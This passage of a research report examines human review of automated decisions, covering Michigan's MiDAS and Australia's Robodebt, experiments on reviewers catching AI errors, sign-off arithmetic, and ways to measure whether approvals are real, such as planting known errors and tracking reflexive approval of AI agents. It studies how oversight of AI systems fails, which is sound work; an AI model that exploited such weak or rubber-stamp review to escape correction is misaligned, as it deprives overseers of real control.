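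The claimant then had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS billed the claimant for the overpayment, interest and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If the claimant did not pay, the state took their tax refunds and then part of their wages. One plaintiff's supposed overpayment of $7,095 came with a penalty of $28,380.

Some plaintiffs said they never saw the notices because they had moved or had stopped checking their online accounts once they no longer claimed benefits. Government Technology reports that MiDAS decided cases from as far back as 2007, so an address on file could be years out of date.

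Staff had been more cautious. The state's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, found that employees were reluctant to make fraud findings because they thought them too punitive, and advised the state to change that culture. The older questionnaire gave facts about the allegation and warned that silence would lead to a fraud finding, but the new form did neither. The older one also asked for handwritten answers, which a person had to read.

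CSG suggested only that the system propose a decision and an examiner review it, which is the second of the five positions of control. Even this design favoured the system's proposal, because an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to reject it but not to accept it. The state went further and let the program decide without this review.

According to The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program*, the system produced about 27,000 fraud findings in the year to March 2015, five times the usual number.

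### Checking the 93 and 44 percent figures

According to Michigan's final figure, MiDAS was wrong in 85 percent of the cases it decided alone. Many accounts say it was wrong in 93 percent of those cases and in 44 percent of cases with some staff involvement, but these two figures come from different state reviews.

| Group of cases | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
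| Decided by computer, review of 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, partial count of May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Decided by computer, final count of August 2017 | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final count of August 2017 | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |

Michigan carried out the 2016 review with the US Department of Labor. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) gives the number of cases reviewed, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the number reversed. The review covered fewer than half of the 53,633 fraud cases that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) attributes to the system, so its 93 percent reversal rate does not necessarily hold for all of them.

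*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the final count. It covers all 62,784 of the period's cases in which the state imposed a fraud penalty and the claimant did not appeal, but leaves out 4,955 cases that claimants had already settled by appealing.

If the final count includes all the cases from the 2016 review, about 74 percent of the other 17,800 or so computer decisions were reversed. The 2016 cases therefore had a higher reversal rate than the rest, so 85 percent is the right figure to compare with 44 percent.

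The sizes of the two groups changed between announcements. The state's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published in May, reported about 28,000 cases with staff involvement, but the August figure was 22,589. Over the same months, the number decided by computer rose from "more than 20,000" to 40,195. The state gave no reason for either change. Leaving out appealed cases could explain why the first group shrank, but not why the second grew. The Associated Press (2017) reported a 44 percent reversal rate in May, while the state's release that day gave 47.5 percent.

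Many accounts also overstate what a reversal means. The state says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. So 85 percent is the share of fraud findings that were reversed, and the share of people who owed nothing was lower. Still, the penalty of four times the overpayment applied only when the state found fraud, so someone who had made an honest mistake could be billed five times the right amount.

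The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people. That figure was the state's May 2017 estimate of everyone whose case was under review, including people whose fraud findings the state later upheld. The final count was 49,910 people. SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* reports 43,928 reversed cases in total, which would involve about 35,000 people if they were spread among people in the same way as all the cases.

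### What staff involvement added

Because nobody assigned cases to staff at random, the difference between 85 and 44 percent could have very different explanations. One is that having a person involved reduced the share of unjustified findings. If investigators had also achieved the 44 percent rate on the computer's cases, they would have prevented about 16,500 unjustified findings.

The computer's group could have had a higher error rate than the investigators' group even if staff review made no difference. Suppose investigators approved every fraud finding they saw, and 90 percent of findings were wrong in weak cases and 30 percent in strong ones. If weak cases made up 90 percent of the computer's group but only 25 percent of the investigators' group, the error rates would be 84 percent for the computer's group and 45 percent for the investigators' group.

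The other possibility is that staff caught most of the errors. The state's count includes only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so it omits any suspicions that investigators dismissed. Suppose investigators received 100 flagged cases, 85 of them unfounded, and dismissed 73 of the unfounded cases and no others. They would have stopped 86 percent of the false accusations, but 12 of the 27 resulting fraud findings, or 44 percent, would still be wrong.

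We could choose between these accounts only if the state had published how it selected cases for investigators and how many of those cases the investigators dismissed. The state's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) says only that these cases involved staff and contact with the claimant.

The court records make the second account harder to believe, at least for some cases, because they show that "staff involvement" could mean very little. MiDAS recorded "batch" beside each step it carried out itself and an employee's name beside the others. In both of one plaintiff's cases, an employee opened the file and MiDAS then moved it from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. In another case, an employee typed in a man's handwritten answers from two years earlier, and MiDAS closed the case about four hours later. The state's witness believed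 that an examiner had made the findings against a third plaintiff, but the decisions were marked "batch" and were made seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

A fourth plaintiff's file had employees' names beside nearly every step. She later won her appeal, so employees seem to have made the wrong decision themselves. They had to use the same decision rules as the program, under which an unanswered questionnaire counted as fraud.

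The 44 percent error rate is therefore evidence against Michigan's form of human review as well as against the automated system. Staff were involved in the process that produced nearly 10,000 unjustified findings. If an office responds to a failure like MiDAS by adding a person to each case, but gives that person the same rules and no time to contact the claimant, its decisions could still be wrong almost half the time.

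### Robodebt and the averaged income

Australia's scheme affected far more people. The country's main working-age benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax records that the government used gave income for the whole year or for a longer period of employment. Robodebt spread the total evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as the person's real earnings:

assumed income per fortnight = annual income ÷ 26

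The calculation is correct only for someone who earns the same amount all year. Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims the benefit. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 in each of the other 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in total.

| During the 13 fortnights on benefit | What happened | After averaging |
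|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due in total | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit paid | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the formula assigns half of her wages to the months when she was unemployed. It makes the same kind of error for anyone who claims for part of the year and works for the rest, so the errors do not cancel out. The government also added a 10 percent recovery fee to many of the debts, which would bring the bill in this example to A$6,435.

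Before Robodebt, a mismatch with the tax records was a reason for an officer to investigate, and the officer could ask the employer for pay records to work out what the person had earned each fortnight. Under the new scheme, the government wrote to recipients and asked them to confirm or correct the tax figure online, sometimes for a job that had ended years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find their payslips, the system averaged the tax figure across fortnights. The government started about 20,000 of these inquiries a year when officers did the work, and as many as 20,000 a week at the height of the scheme.

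A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that this kind of averaging had no basis in social security law, and that government lawyers had said so in 2014, before the scheme began. But the proposal sent to ministers for approval mentioned neither the averaging nor the need to change the law. The commission also heard from families of people who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

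Appeals did little to stop the scheme. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that an averaged income could not prove a debt. The government accepted these rulings for the people concerned but kept using the method for everyone else. It did not appeal to a higher level, where a decision would have been public. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging alone was not valid.

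The Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021 and put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. It agreed to repay the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval, after the Royal Commission revealed how much officials knew.

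Michigan's bill was smaller than Australia's. After its reviews, the state set out to refund $20.8 million. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could also seek damages for a breach of their constitutional rights, and the state later agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case.

### Four causes

It is tempting to blame both disasters on the missing staff, but at least three other things went wrong at the same time.

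Both systems used bad rules. Like Australia, Michigan averaged people's income over time, a method it called income spreading. The state found that one plaintiff had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks, which looks more like a quarterly total divided by 13 than real wages. She later admitted fraud in a settlement while bankrupt, so her case illustrates the method but does not prove that she was innocent. Michigan's rule that an unanswered questionnaire meant intentional fraud was even cruder, because someone who had moved house would probably not answer either.

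Both governments also shifted the burden of proof. Officers who suspect fraud normally have to find evidence of it, but here citizens had to disprove the government's claim, often with old records and on a short deadline. Courts have disagreed about how serious this was in Michigan. In 2023 a federal appeals court granted immunity to two state supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (published on FindLaw). It reasoned that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a right of appeal before the state took any money, and that no earlier case clearly made this procedure unlawful. The court did not decide whether the notices were adequate.

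A right of appeal may also fail in practice. Grant Bauserman, after whom the Michigan Supreme Court case is named, protested a $19,910 bill on time. The state's hearing office sent the matter back to the benefit office, which seized his tax refund six months after the original finding. Three months later, the benefit office declared its findings void and returned the money.

Both governments also expected the systems to improve their finances. The Ford School says Michigan adopted MiDAS to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue. Michigan Public reports that the fund holding the penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature took $10 million from it to balance the state budget. In Australia, the government had announced the expected savings in advance, so officials who questioned the method were also questioning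 the budget. This does not show that anyone wanted false debts, but a government that expects to profit from fraud findings can see a rise in them as success.

The removal of staff was the fourth cause, and it made the other three worse. Officers who had to look up pay records could not have handled 20,000 cases a week, so the slowness of the old process limited the harm a bad rule could do. Removing staff would have mattered much less if the rule had been sound. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lets a machine assign most of its injury codes, but it measured the error rate and kept a way to send difficult cases to people. Michigan and Australia expanded their systems without doing either properly.

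### What a reviewer could have caught

Michigan's partial count of May 2017 gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases that already had some staff involvement. They can be used to roughly separate errors that an ordinary reviewer could have caught from those that needed a change in the rules.

| Reason for the reversal | Share | Approximate cases | What a reviewer would have needed |
|---|---|---|---|
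| The state had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% | 4,950 | Weekly pay records, or authority to reject the method |
| The claimant supplied new information when contacted | 15% | 1,030 | A successful conversation before the decision |
| Information reached the file after the decision | 7.5% | 515 | A longer wait or a second look |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% | 340 | A check of the original calculation |
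| A judge had returned the case | 0.5% | 30 | Depends on the case |

A careful reviewer who phoned the claimant, waited for late documents and checked the sums might have prevented about 28 percent of these errors. The other 72 percent came from a method that the state had approved and the US Department of Labor later disallowed, so a reviewer who followed instructions would have approved them all.

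Some claimants whose averaging cases the state reversed may have worked in the weeks in question. The state reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers were slow to cooperate. But without those figures the state could not show that the claimants had worked, and a reviewer who insisted on weekly evidence would have left the cases open or dropped them.

Australia's experience supports the same conclusion. In the scheme's first phase, from July 2015, compliance staff still worked on the cases by hand, but they also used averaging. Staff cannot make a result lawful by carefully applying an unlawful rule, so someone has to question the rule itself.

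People had that chance in both countries. In Michigan, according to a 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (FindLaw), the lawyer Stephen Geskey testified that he had recommended against the decision rules for fraud and that his advice was not followed. He also said he had not reviewed whether income spreading was legal. The manager whose team drafted the forms could not recall any discussion of whether they gave people a fair hearing. In Australia, lawyers gave the right answer, but officials went ahead anyway.

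Michigan's fraud questionnaires and findings looked as if a person had approved them, because they carried the name of the benefit office's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, under the words "authorized by". She had authority over the forms and any changes to the system, but she did not examine individual cases. Claimants could see from her name who was responsible, but not whether anyone had checked the evidence.

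The most workable reading of Webb's proposal, as suggested earlier, is that people should approve rules and leave individual cases to the machine. The experience of Michigan and Australia is a problem for this idea. Both governments approved their rules, but they lacked evidence about the results and somebody with both the power and the will to act on it.

If 85 percent of findings are wrong, a random sample of 20 will contain about 17 wrong ones, so even a small recheck would very likely have shown how serious the problem was. Reviewers would have had to contact claimants and obtain weekly wage figures, though, because an auditor who reapplied the state's own decision rules would have confirmed nearly all the findings.

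Michigan's existing appeal records also contained evidence about the accuracy of its fraud findings. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld only 8 percent of the fraud findings that people appealed, compared with 21 percent of the state's other decisions. People tend to appeal when they have a good case, so 8 percent understates the accuracy of the findings as a whole. But the same bias affected the other decisions, and judges upheld those far more often. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

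Moffet-Massey had the system switched off that August after staff warned her that it was finding fraud too often. The next month, a US Department of Labor official told her that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud findings at all. She replied that her staff had searched the manuals and found no such limit. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on a mismatch identified by a computer.

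### What carries over to statistics

A statistical office that needs only average annual income could properly use averaging. In the Australian example, spreading A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives the right total for the year. But the averaged data would badly distort a table of how many people work in a given fortnight, because the woman would appear to have worked in all 26 instead of 13. Approval therefore has to cover the use of the data as well as the calculation.

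MiDAS treated a failure to respond as evidence of guilt. A survey office would make a similar mistake if it recorded everyone who skipped the wage question as having no wages.

The strongest argument for having a person decide each fraud case is that someone who faces a penalty has a claim to be heard before the state takes their money, even if a machine would be right more often than an official. This argument does not apply to statistical coding, because a respondent whose job gets the wrong industry code loses no money and faces no accusation. A false debt is also harder to undo than a wrong code, because a refund two years later does not reverse a bankruptcy. The case for human approval in coding therefore has to rest on accuracy, and the evidence from injury coding is against it.

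People with false debts can object, and objections eventually brought down both systems, through tribunals, lawsuits, journalists and politicians. Official statistics lack this important safeguard because respondents never see the codes assigned to their answers, so they can't object to wrong ones.

Even objections are an unreliable way to detect errors. In Michigan, people settled 4,955 fraud cases through appeals, while 62,784 went unappealed, although the penalty could be four times the supposed overpayment. The state later reversed about 70 percent of the unappealed findings. Since so many people did not or could not contest a bill for thousands of dollars, a statistical office can't treat a lack of complaints as a sign that its codes are right and has to look for errors itself.

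## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Michigan's records cannot show how much difference staff made, because nobody assigned cases to them at random. Experimenters can assign cases at random, and they can also give reviewers known errors and count how many they miss. Reviewers can accept a wrong answer from the machine, which is the mistake automation bias leads to, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. The second mistake gets less attention, but it can do more harm when the machine is accurate.

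### The suggested-codes trial

In 2015 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) planned an experiment on having a machine suggest injury survey codes and a clerk make the final decision. Kaplan proposed to recruit 1,260 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, because the bureau had too few injury coders for a trial and worried that a bad early version might permanently discourage them from using suggestions.

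Each participant would read 24 fictional injury reports and choose the worker's job title from a list of ten. A control group of 60 would get no help. The other 1,200 would see three suggested titles, and the trial would vary how they saw them:

- The instructions described the program either as highly accurate or as still prone to mistakes.
- The suggestions came with probabilities, with a ranking or with neither.
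- The suggestions appeared either before the participant's first choice or after it, with a chance to change the answer.

In half of the cases, the probabilities or ranks contradicted the report. For example, the program might give "firefighter" a low probability for someone who spends the day putting out fires. Anyone who followed the score in such a case would show automation bias. But the correct title was always among the three suggestions, so the trial could not test what people do when the program's suggestions leave out the right answer. The reports with full job duties also always came first, so the effects of practice or tiredness could have been mistaken for an effect of missing detail.

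Kaplan's document is a request for approval written before the trial, so it contains no results. It describes the trial as one phase of a project that would later test real coders. At the time, BLS was already letting the machine assign some codes by itself. Other researchers later answered some of Kaplan's questions in their own experiments.

### Errors that reviewers catch and miss

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Its predictions came partly from research on dependent verification, a survey-coding practice in which a checker sees the first coder's answer.

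Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Beside each table was a value presented as AI output, which the participant had to accept or reject. The researchers had actually chosen the values by hand, which let them control the errors, and experts had already determined the correct answers. The results come from the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong value. Participants judged about 67 percent of these tables correctly, but their accuracy depended heavily on the kind of error.

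| Error in the suggested value | What the reviewer had to do | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| A misspelt number, such as two digits confused | Compare it with the table | 82% |
| A value from the wrong year or category | Check the row and column | about 77% |
| A value that broke a definition in the instructions | Understand and apply the rule | 31% |

The last kind of error is the most worrying for statistical coding, because a model that has not learned a rule will break it repeatedly. Coding the bank's IT worker under "information" is an example.

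Review can therefore increase the share of errors that are systematic, even as it reduces the total. Suppose a machine makes 500 typing mistakes and 500 rule mistakes. If reviewers catch 82 percent of the typing mistakes and 31 percent of the rule mistakes, 90 typing mistakes and 345 rule mistakes remain. The share of errors with a common cause has risen from half to almost four in five.

Participants also rejected correct values. To recognise the right value in one table, they had to know two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21 percent judged it correctly, and the rest would have introduced an error.

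Beck and colleagues tried several ways to change how people reviewed. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected one. This extra work made them reject less often, so they missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy was slightly higher than that of the other participants (68 against 66 percent), but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor showing people three wrong values at the start had a clear effect.

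People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct values. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests an office should be careful about choosing its most enthusiastic AI users as reviewers.

### When a suggestion changes the answer

Reviewers sometimes adopt the definition of a category implied by the AI's labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 online workers, who labelled quotations from community discussions in New York and Boston with themes such as reasons for getting vaccinated. Five people labelled each quotation.

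In the main test, which used the New York discussions, majority votes among people who worked without help selected only 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 suggested. When other workers could see GPT-4's labels, their majority votes selected 81 to 87 percent of them, depending on how the screen presented the labels. The effect was strong even when the screen identified the labels as coming from AI.

The totals also changed. Workers applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotations without help and to 19 with GPT-4's suggestions. A table of people's reasons for getting vaccinated would have looked quite different, even though the quotations were the same.

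The suggestions did not save time either. Workers averaged 54 seconds per quotation without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's help, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They did feel more confident in their answers.

The labels were a matter of interpretation, so some of the changes may have been improvements. But the experiment shows how easily an office could spoil its own gold standard. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's answers on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed labels and wrongly added ones. The same answers scored 0.47 against labels that people had chosen alone and 0.79 against labels that people had chosen with the model's help. Experts who build a gold standard should therefore never see the model's codes before choosing their own.

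### People and machines against the better of the two

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and occurred mainly in tasks that required a decision.

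Combining people with AI tended to give better results than either alone when the people were more accurate to begin with, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was more accurate. In injury coding, the machine was more accurate than the whole human process, so having a clerk approve each of its codes could easily reduce accuracy.

In most of the pooled experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Very few divided the cases between the person and the AI, so this finding does not count against sending the AI's uncertain cases to people. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most of today's language models, so the average is a poor guide to how well any particular arrangement would work now.

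Experienced people can still overrule an algorithm when it is right. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Carrier Management (2015) describes similar behaviour in a study of more than 300,000 hires for low-skill service jobs at 15 companies. Managers picked worse candidates than the algorithm recommended, judged by how long new employees stayed. The study was not a randomised experiment, though, and managers may have cared about qualities other than staying in the job.

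Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). The experiments had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and those in the third were civil servants. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts after receiving a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. None of the experiments found that people followed the algorithm more than the expert.

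This is only partly reassuring, because people who accept every prediction from either source would also show no difference between the two. The comparison tests whether a machine has special influence, but an office also needs to know whether its staff notice wrong answers.

In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal had made them more careful. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. An average catch rate can hide a lower rate for some groups, so an office should measure the rate separately for the groups most at risk.

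### The arithmetic of sign-off

Whether review helps depends on three numbers. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and f the share of its right answers that they spoil. The error rate after review is:

remaining error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The errors left after human review are the ones reviewers miss plus the ones they add. Suppose reviewers correct 60 percent of the AI's errors and change 2 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is wrong in 10 percent of cases, reviewers miss errors in 4 percent of cases and add errors in 1.8 percent, so the error rate falls to 5.8 percent. If the AI is wrong in only 2 percent of cases, the same reviewers miss errors in 0.8 percent and add errors in 1.96 percent, so the error rate rises to 2.76 percent.

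Review reduces errors only if people correct more answers than they spoil:

ec > (1 − e)f

Dividing both sides by ef gives the break-even condition:

c/f > (1 − e)/e

The right-hand side is the number of correct answers for each wrong one. As the machine improves, reviewers see more correct answers they could wrongly change and fewer errors they could fix.

| Machine's error rate | c/f must exceed | Catch rate needed if f is 2% | Error after review if c is 60% and f is 2% |
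|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 9 | 18% | 5.8% |
| 6% | 15.7 | 31% | 4.3% |
| 3% | 32.3 | 65% | 3.1% |
| 2% | 49 | 98% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 99 | impossible | 2.4% |

With these reviewers, the break-even point is a machine error rate of about 3.2 percent.

The formula also assumes that a reviewer who spots an error replaces it with the right answer. But in coding, a clerk may replace one wrong code with another. If only 70 percent of the clerk's corrections are right, c falls from 60 to 42 percent, and review cuts a 10 percent error rate to 7.6 percent instead of 5.8.

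The results from Beck and colleagues allow a rough estimate of both rates. If the four wrong values included one of each kind (with the wrong year and the wrong category counted separately), participants caught about two-thirds of them. Their overall score then implies that they rejected about a third of the correct values, mostly because of the difficult electricity table. Without that table, the estimate falls to about 10 percent. Even then, review would help only if the machine's error rate were above 13 percent, and it would raise a 6 percent error rate to about 11 percent.

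Trained clerks should spoil far fewer answers than online workers who have had a few minutes of instruction. Participants also saw far more errors than a clerk would, which may have made them readier to reject. But people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched images for a particular kind of object. They missed it 7 percent of the time when it was in half of the images, but 30 percent when it was in 1 percent of them. An office therefore cannot assume that c measured in a training exercise full of errors will be the same in daily work.

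The language model that codes jobs for the American Community Survey has an error rate of about 6 percent on the codes it assigns by itself, roughly a million a year. If clerks reviewed all of these codes, corrected 60 percent of the wrong ones and spoiled 2 percent of the right ones, they would remove a net total of about 17,000 errors a year. At Webb's pace of 400 to 800 cases a day, each clerk would remove a net 7 to 14 errors a day. If clerks still corrected 60 percent of the wrong codes but spoiled more than 3.8 percent of the right ones, they would add more errors than they removed.

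The formula counts all errors equally, which is reasonable for routine coding but not for a fraud finding. If a false accusation does much more harm than a missed case of fraud, an office may want a reviewer who stops many false accusations, even if that reviewer misses more fraud. That office should give each kind of error its own weight instead of relying on the overall rate.

### Green's critique and the replies

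*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms. It concludes that people usually cannot do the oversight these policies call for. Requiring it can make things worse, because a government can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person overseeing it. The requirement also shifts blame from the people who chose the system to the front-line employee who failed to catch its mistakes.

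Michigan's fraud notices, which carried the name of an official who had not examined the cases, fit this argument well.

Green would require agencies to prove that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and that the proposed human oversight works, before they adopt it. The public and its representatives would then review that evidence. Some systems may be unacceptable with or without a human reviewer, so it does not follow from his argument that governments should just remove the reviewer.

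In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested with 199 people whether better interfaces can make users think about an AI's advice. Some participants had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's, some had to wait for its answer, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding an explanation did, but they did not eliminate it. People also liked the most effective designs least, so an office that chooses software by staff satisfaction may choose a less effective one.

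Another option is to give reviewers fewer, harder cases. Suppose a machine codes 10,000 answers with an error rate of 5 percent. It flags 2,000 as uncertain, and 20 percent of these are wrong, compared with 1.25 percent of the other 8,000. The reviewers again correct 60 percent of the errors and make 2 percent of the correct answers wrong.

| What people review | Cases reviewed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
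| Nothing | 0 | 500 |
| All cases | 10,000 | 390 |
| Only the flagged cases | 2,000 | 292 |

Reviewing only the flagged cases takes a fifth of the work and leaves fewer errors, because reviewers would introduce more errors in the easy cases than they corrected. If the flagged cases are so hard that reviewers correct only 50 percent of errors and change 5 percent of right answers to wrong ones, 380 errors remain, which is still slightly fewer than if they reviewed everything.

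*Bayesian decision support for coding occupational injury data* estimates that the system would code real injury cases with about 86.5 percent accuracy, similar to the original manual coding, if well-trained coders reviewed the 26 percent of cases it flagged. This estimate depends on an assumption about how well the coders would perform. Reviewing only flagged cases also misses mistakes the system makes with high confidence, so an audit sample is still needed to find them.

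A third response is to have people judge each case before they see the machine's answer. A machine's mistake then goes unnoticed only if the person makes the same one. Suppose a machine gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a clerk working separately repeats 20 of these mistakes and makes 90 others on cases the machine got right. An expert then reviews the 170 cases where the two answers differ. If the expert gets 90 percent of those right, 37 errors remain, fewer than the 58 left by ordinary sign-off in the earlier example. But a clerk has to code every case, and an expert has to settle the disagreements, so this method makes more sense for an audit sample or a high-stakes decision than for coding a million job titles.

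*WhoSaidIt* (2026) applied this approach to labelling what people's remarks revealed about them. Annotators chose labels before seeing the language model's choices. Their labels were usually right, but they missed many others. One annotator missed that an Italian remark, "This doesn't look vegetarian!", suggested the speaker was vegetarian, but the model flagged it. Experts then rechecked some cases, mainly those where annotators and the model disagreed. In these cases, annotators had found only about half of the correct examples for many labels, though they probably missed a smaller share overall. Showing people the model's suggestion after they have chosen can still help them notice what they missed, and the office keeps a record of their initial judgement.

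These replies weaken Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but they support his demand for evidence. Each works only under certain conditions, and an office has to show that its own review meets them. None would have helped against a faulty rule such as Michigan's income averaging.

### Measuring whether approval is real

As people gain experience with AI agents, they tend to approve each step less often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which can ask permission before it acts. New users let the agent take every action without asking in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 percent.

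Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to move from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This may be a sensible way to supervise software they can test, but the figures do not show whether experienced users catch more errors. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and people who trust the agent may be more likely to keep using it.

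Even if a government office doesn't let staff switch approval off, those who have come to trust the system can still click "approve" without reading. Where laws require meaningful human involvement, it is important to distinguish these clicks from real reviews.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose judging an approval step by what reviewers do. If a bank's logs showed that staff accept an agent's proposals by reflex, the bank would have to classify the agent as more autonomous, even if its software requires approval for every action. The proposal is a working draft, but its measures would suit a statistical office just as well.

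The easiest measure to collect is the time per approval. If a case takes ten seconds to read and a clerk approves most cases in two seconds, the clerk is not reading them. A longer time is much weaker evidence that the clerk is judging cases correctly. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants spent almost the same time on wrong suggestions as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds). On average, they also spent just as long on cases they misjudged as on cases they got right.

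Edit and rejection rates are more informative when an office knows roughly what to expect:

expected rejection rate = ec + (1 − e)f

If the machine is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and reviewers catch 60 percent of its errors (c) and reject 2 percent of its correct outputs (f), they should reject 7.8 percent of all cases. A clerk who rejects only 0.1 percent is probably approving by reflex. But a clerk who rejects 7.8 percent of cases at random would match the expected rate while raising the error rate to about 16 percent. If the rejection rate falls, the machine may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking.

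The best check is to plant known errors in the review queue and count how many of them reviewers catch. Airports similarly add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Hsu and colleagues recommend that software intercept any planted error that a reviewer approves, so that it never takes effect. In a statistical office, the planted codes must not reach the published tables.

If a clerk reviews 500 codes a day and 1 percent of them are planted errors, the clerk will see 100 planted errors in 20 working days. Catching 60 of them would put the true catch rate between about 50 and 70 percent. The office also needs codes known to be correct to measure f, the share of correct codes that the clerk changes to wrong ones, and it needs far more of these than planted errors. If a clerk wrongly changes 2 out of 100, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 percent, and review could be useful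 at the low end of that range but harmful at the high end. With about 750 cases, the office could estimate a rate of 2 percent to within about one percentage point.

Planted errors also have to resemble the machine's real mistakes. If an office plants only typing errors, it might measure a catch rate of 82 percent while its clerks miss most cases where the model misapplied a rule. The office can find realistic examples in its audit sample and plant them at a low rate, so that reviewers do not become more alert than usual. It should tell staff that some cases are tests, but not which ones.

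If reviewers do badly, the office can reduce their workload, change the review screen or send them only the harder cases. Hsu and colleagues suggest forcing reviewers to engage when a case meets a defined risk trigger. For example, a clerk might have to write down the employer's main business before approving an industry code. The office can then test the change by planting another batch of errors.

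## What AI use and AI errors do to trust in official work

An office may keep the approval step even if its reviewers catch few of the AI's errors, because it believes people trust figures more when a person has approved them. Public trust was one of Webb's three reasons for bounded agency. His argument depends on whether people trust official figures less when AI helped to make them, whether human approval restores that trust, and how much a published error reduces it.

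No published experiment seems to have tested either of the first two points on official statistics. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics regulator, describes studies of trust in official statistics in general as relatively sparse. The nearest evidence comes from surveys about AI in government generally and from experiments on other kinds of work.

### How much people trust official figures now

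The UK Statistics Authority reports that 87 percent of people who expressed a view in its 2023 survey tended to trust ONS. According to Research Live (2024), 83 percent agreed that official statistics are accurate and 72 percent that they are free from political interference. These figures exclude people who answered "don't know", and only 74 percent of respondents had heard of ONS, so the share of all adults who trust it must be lower.

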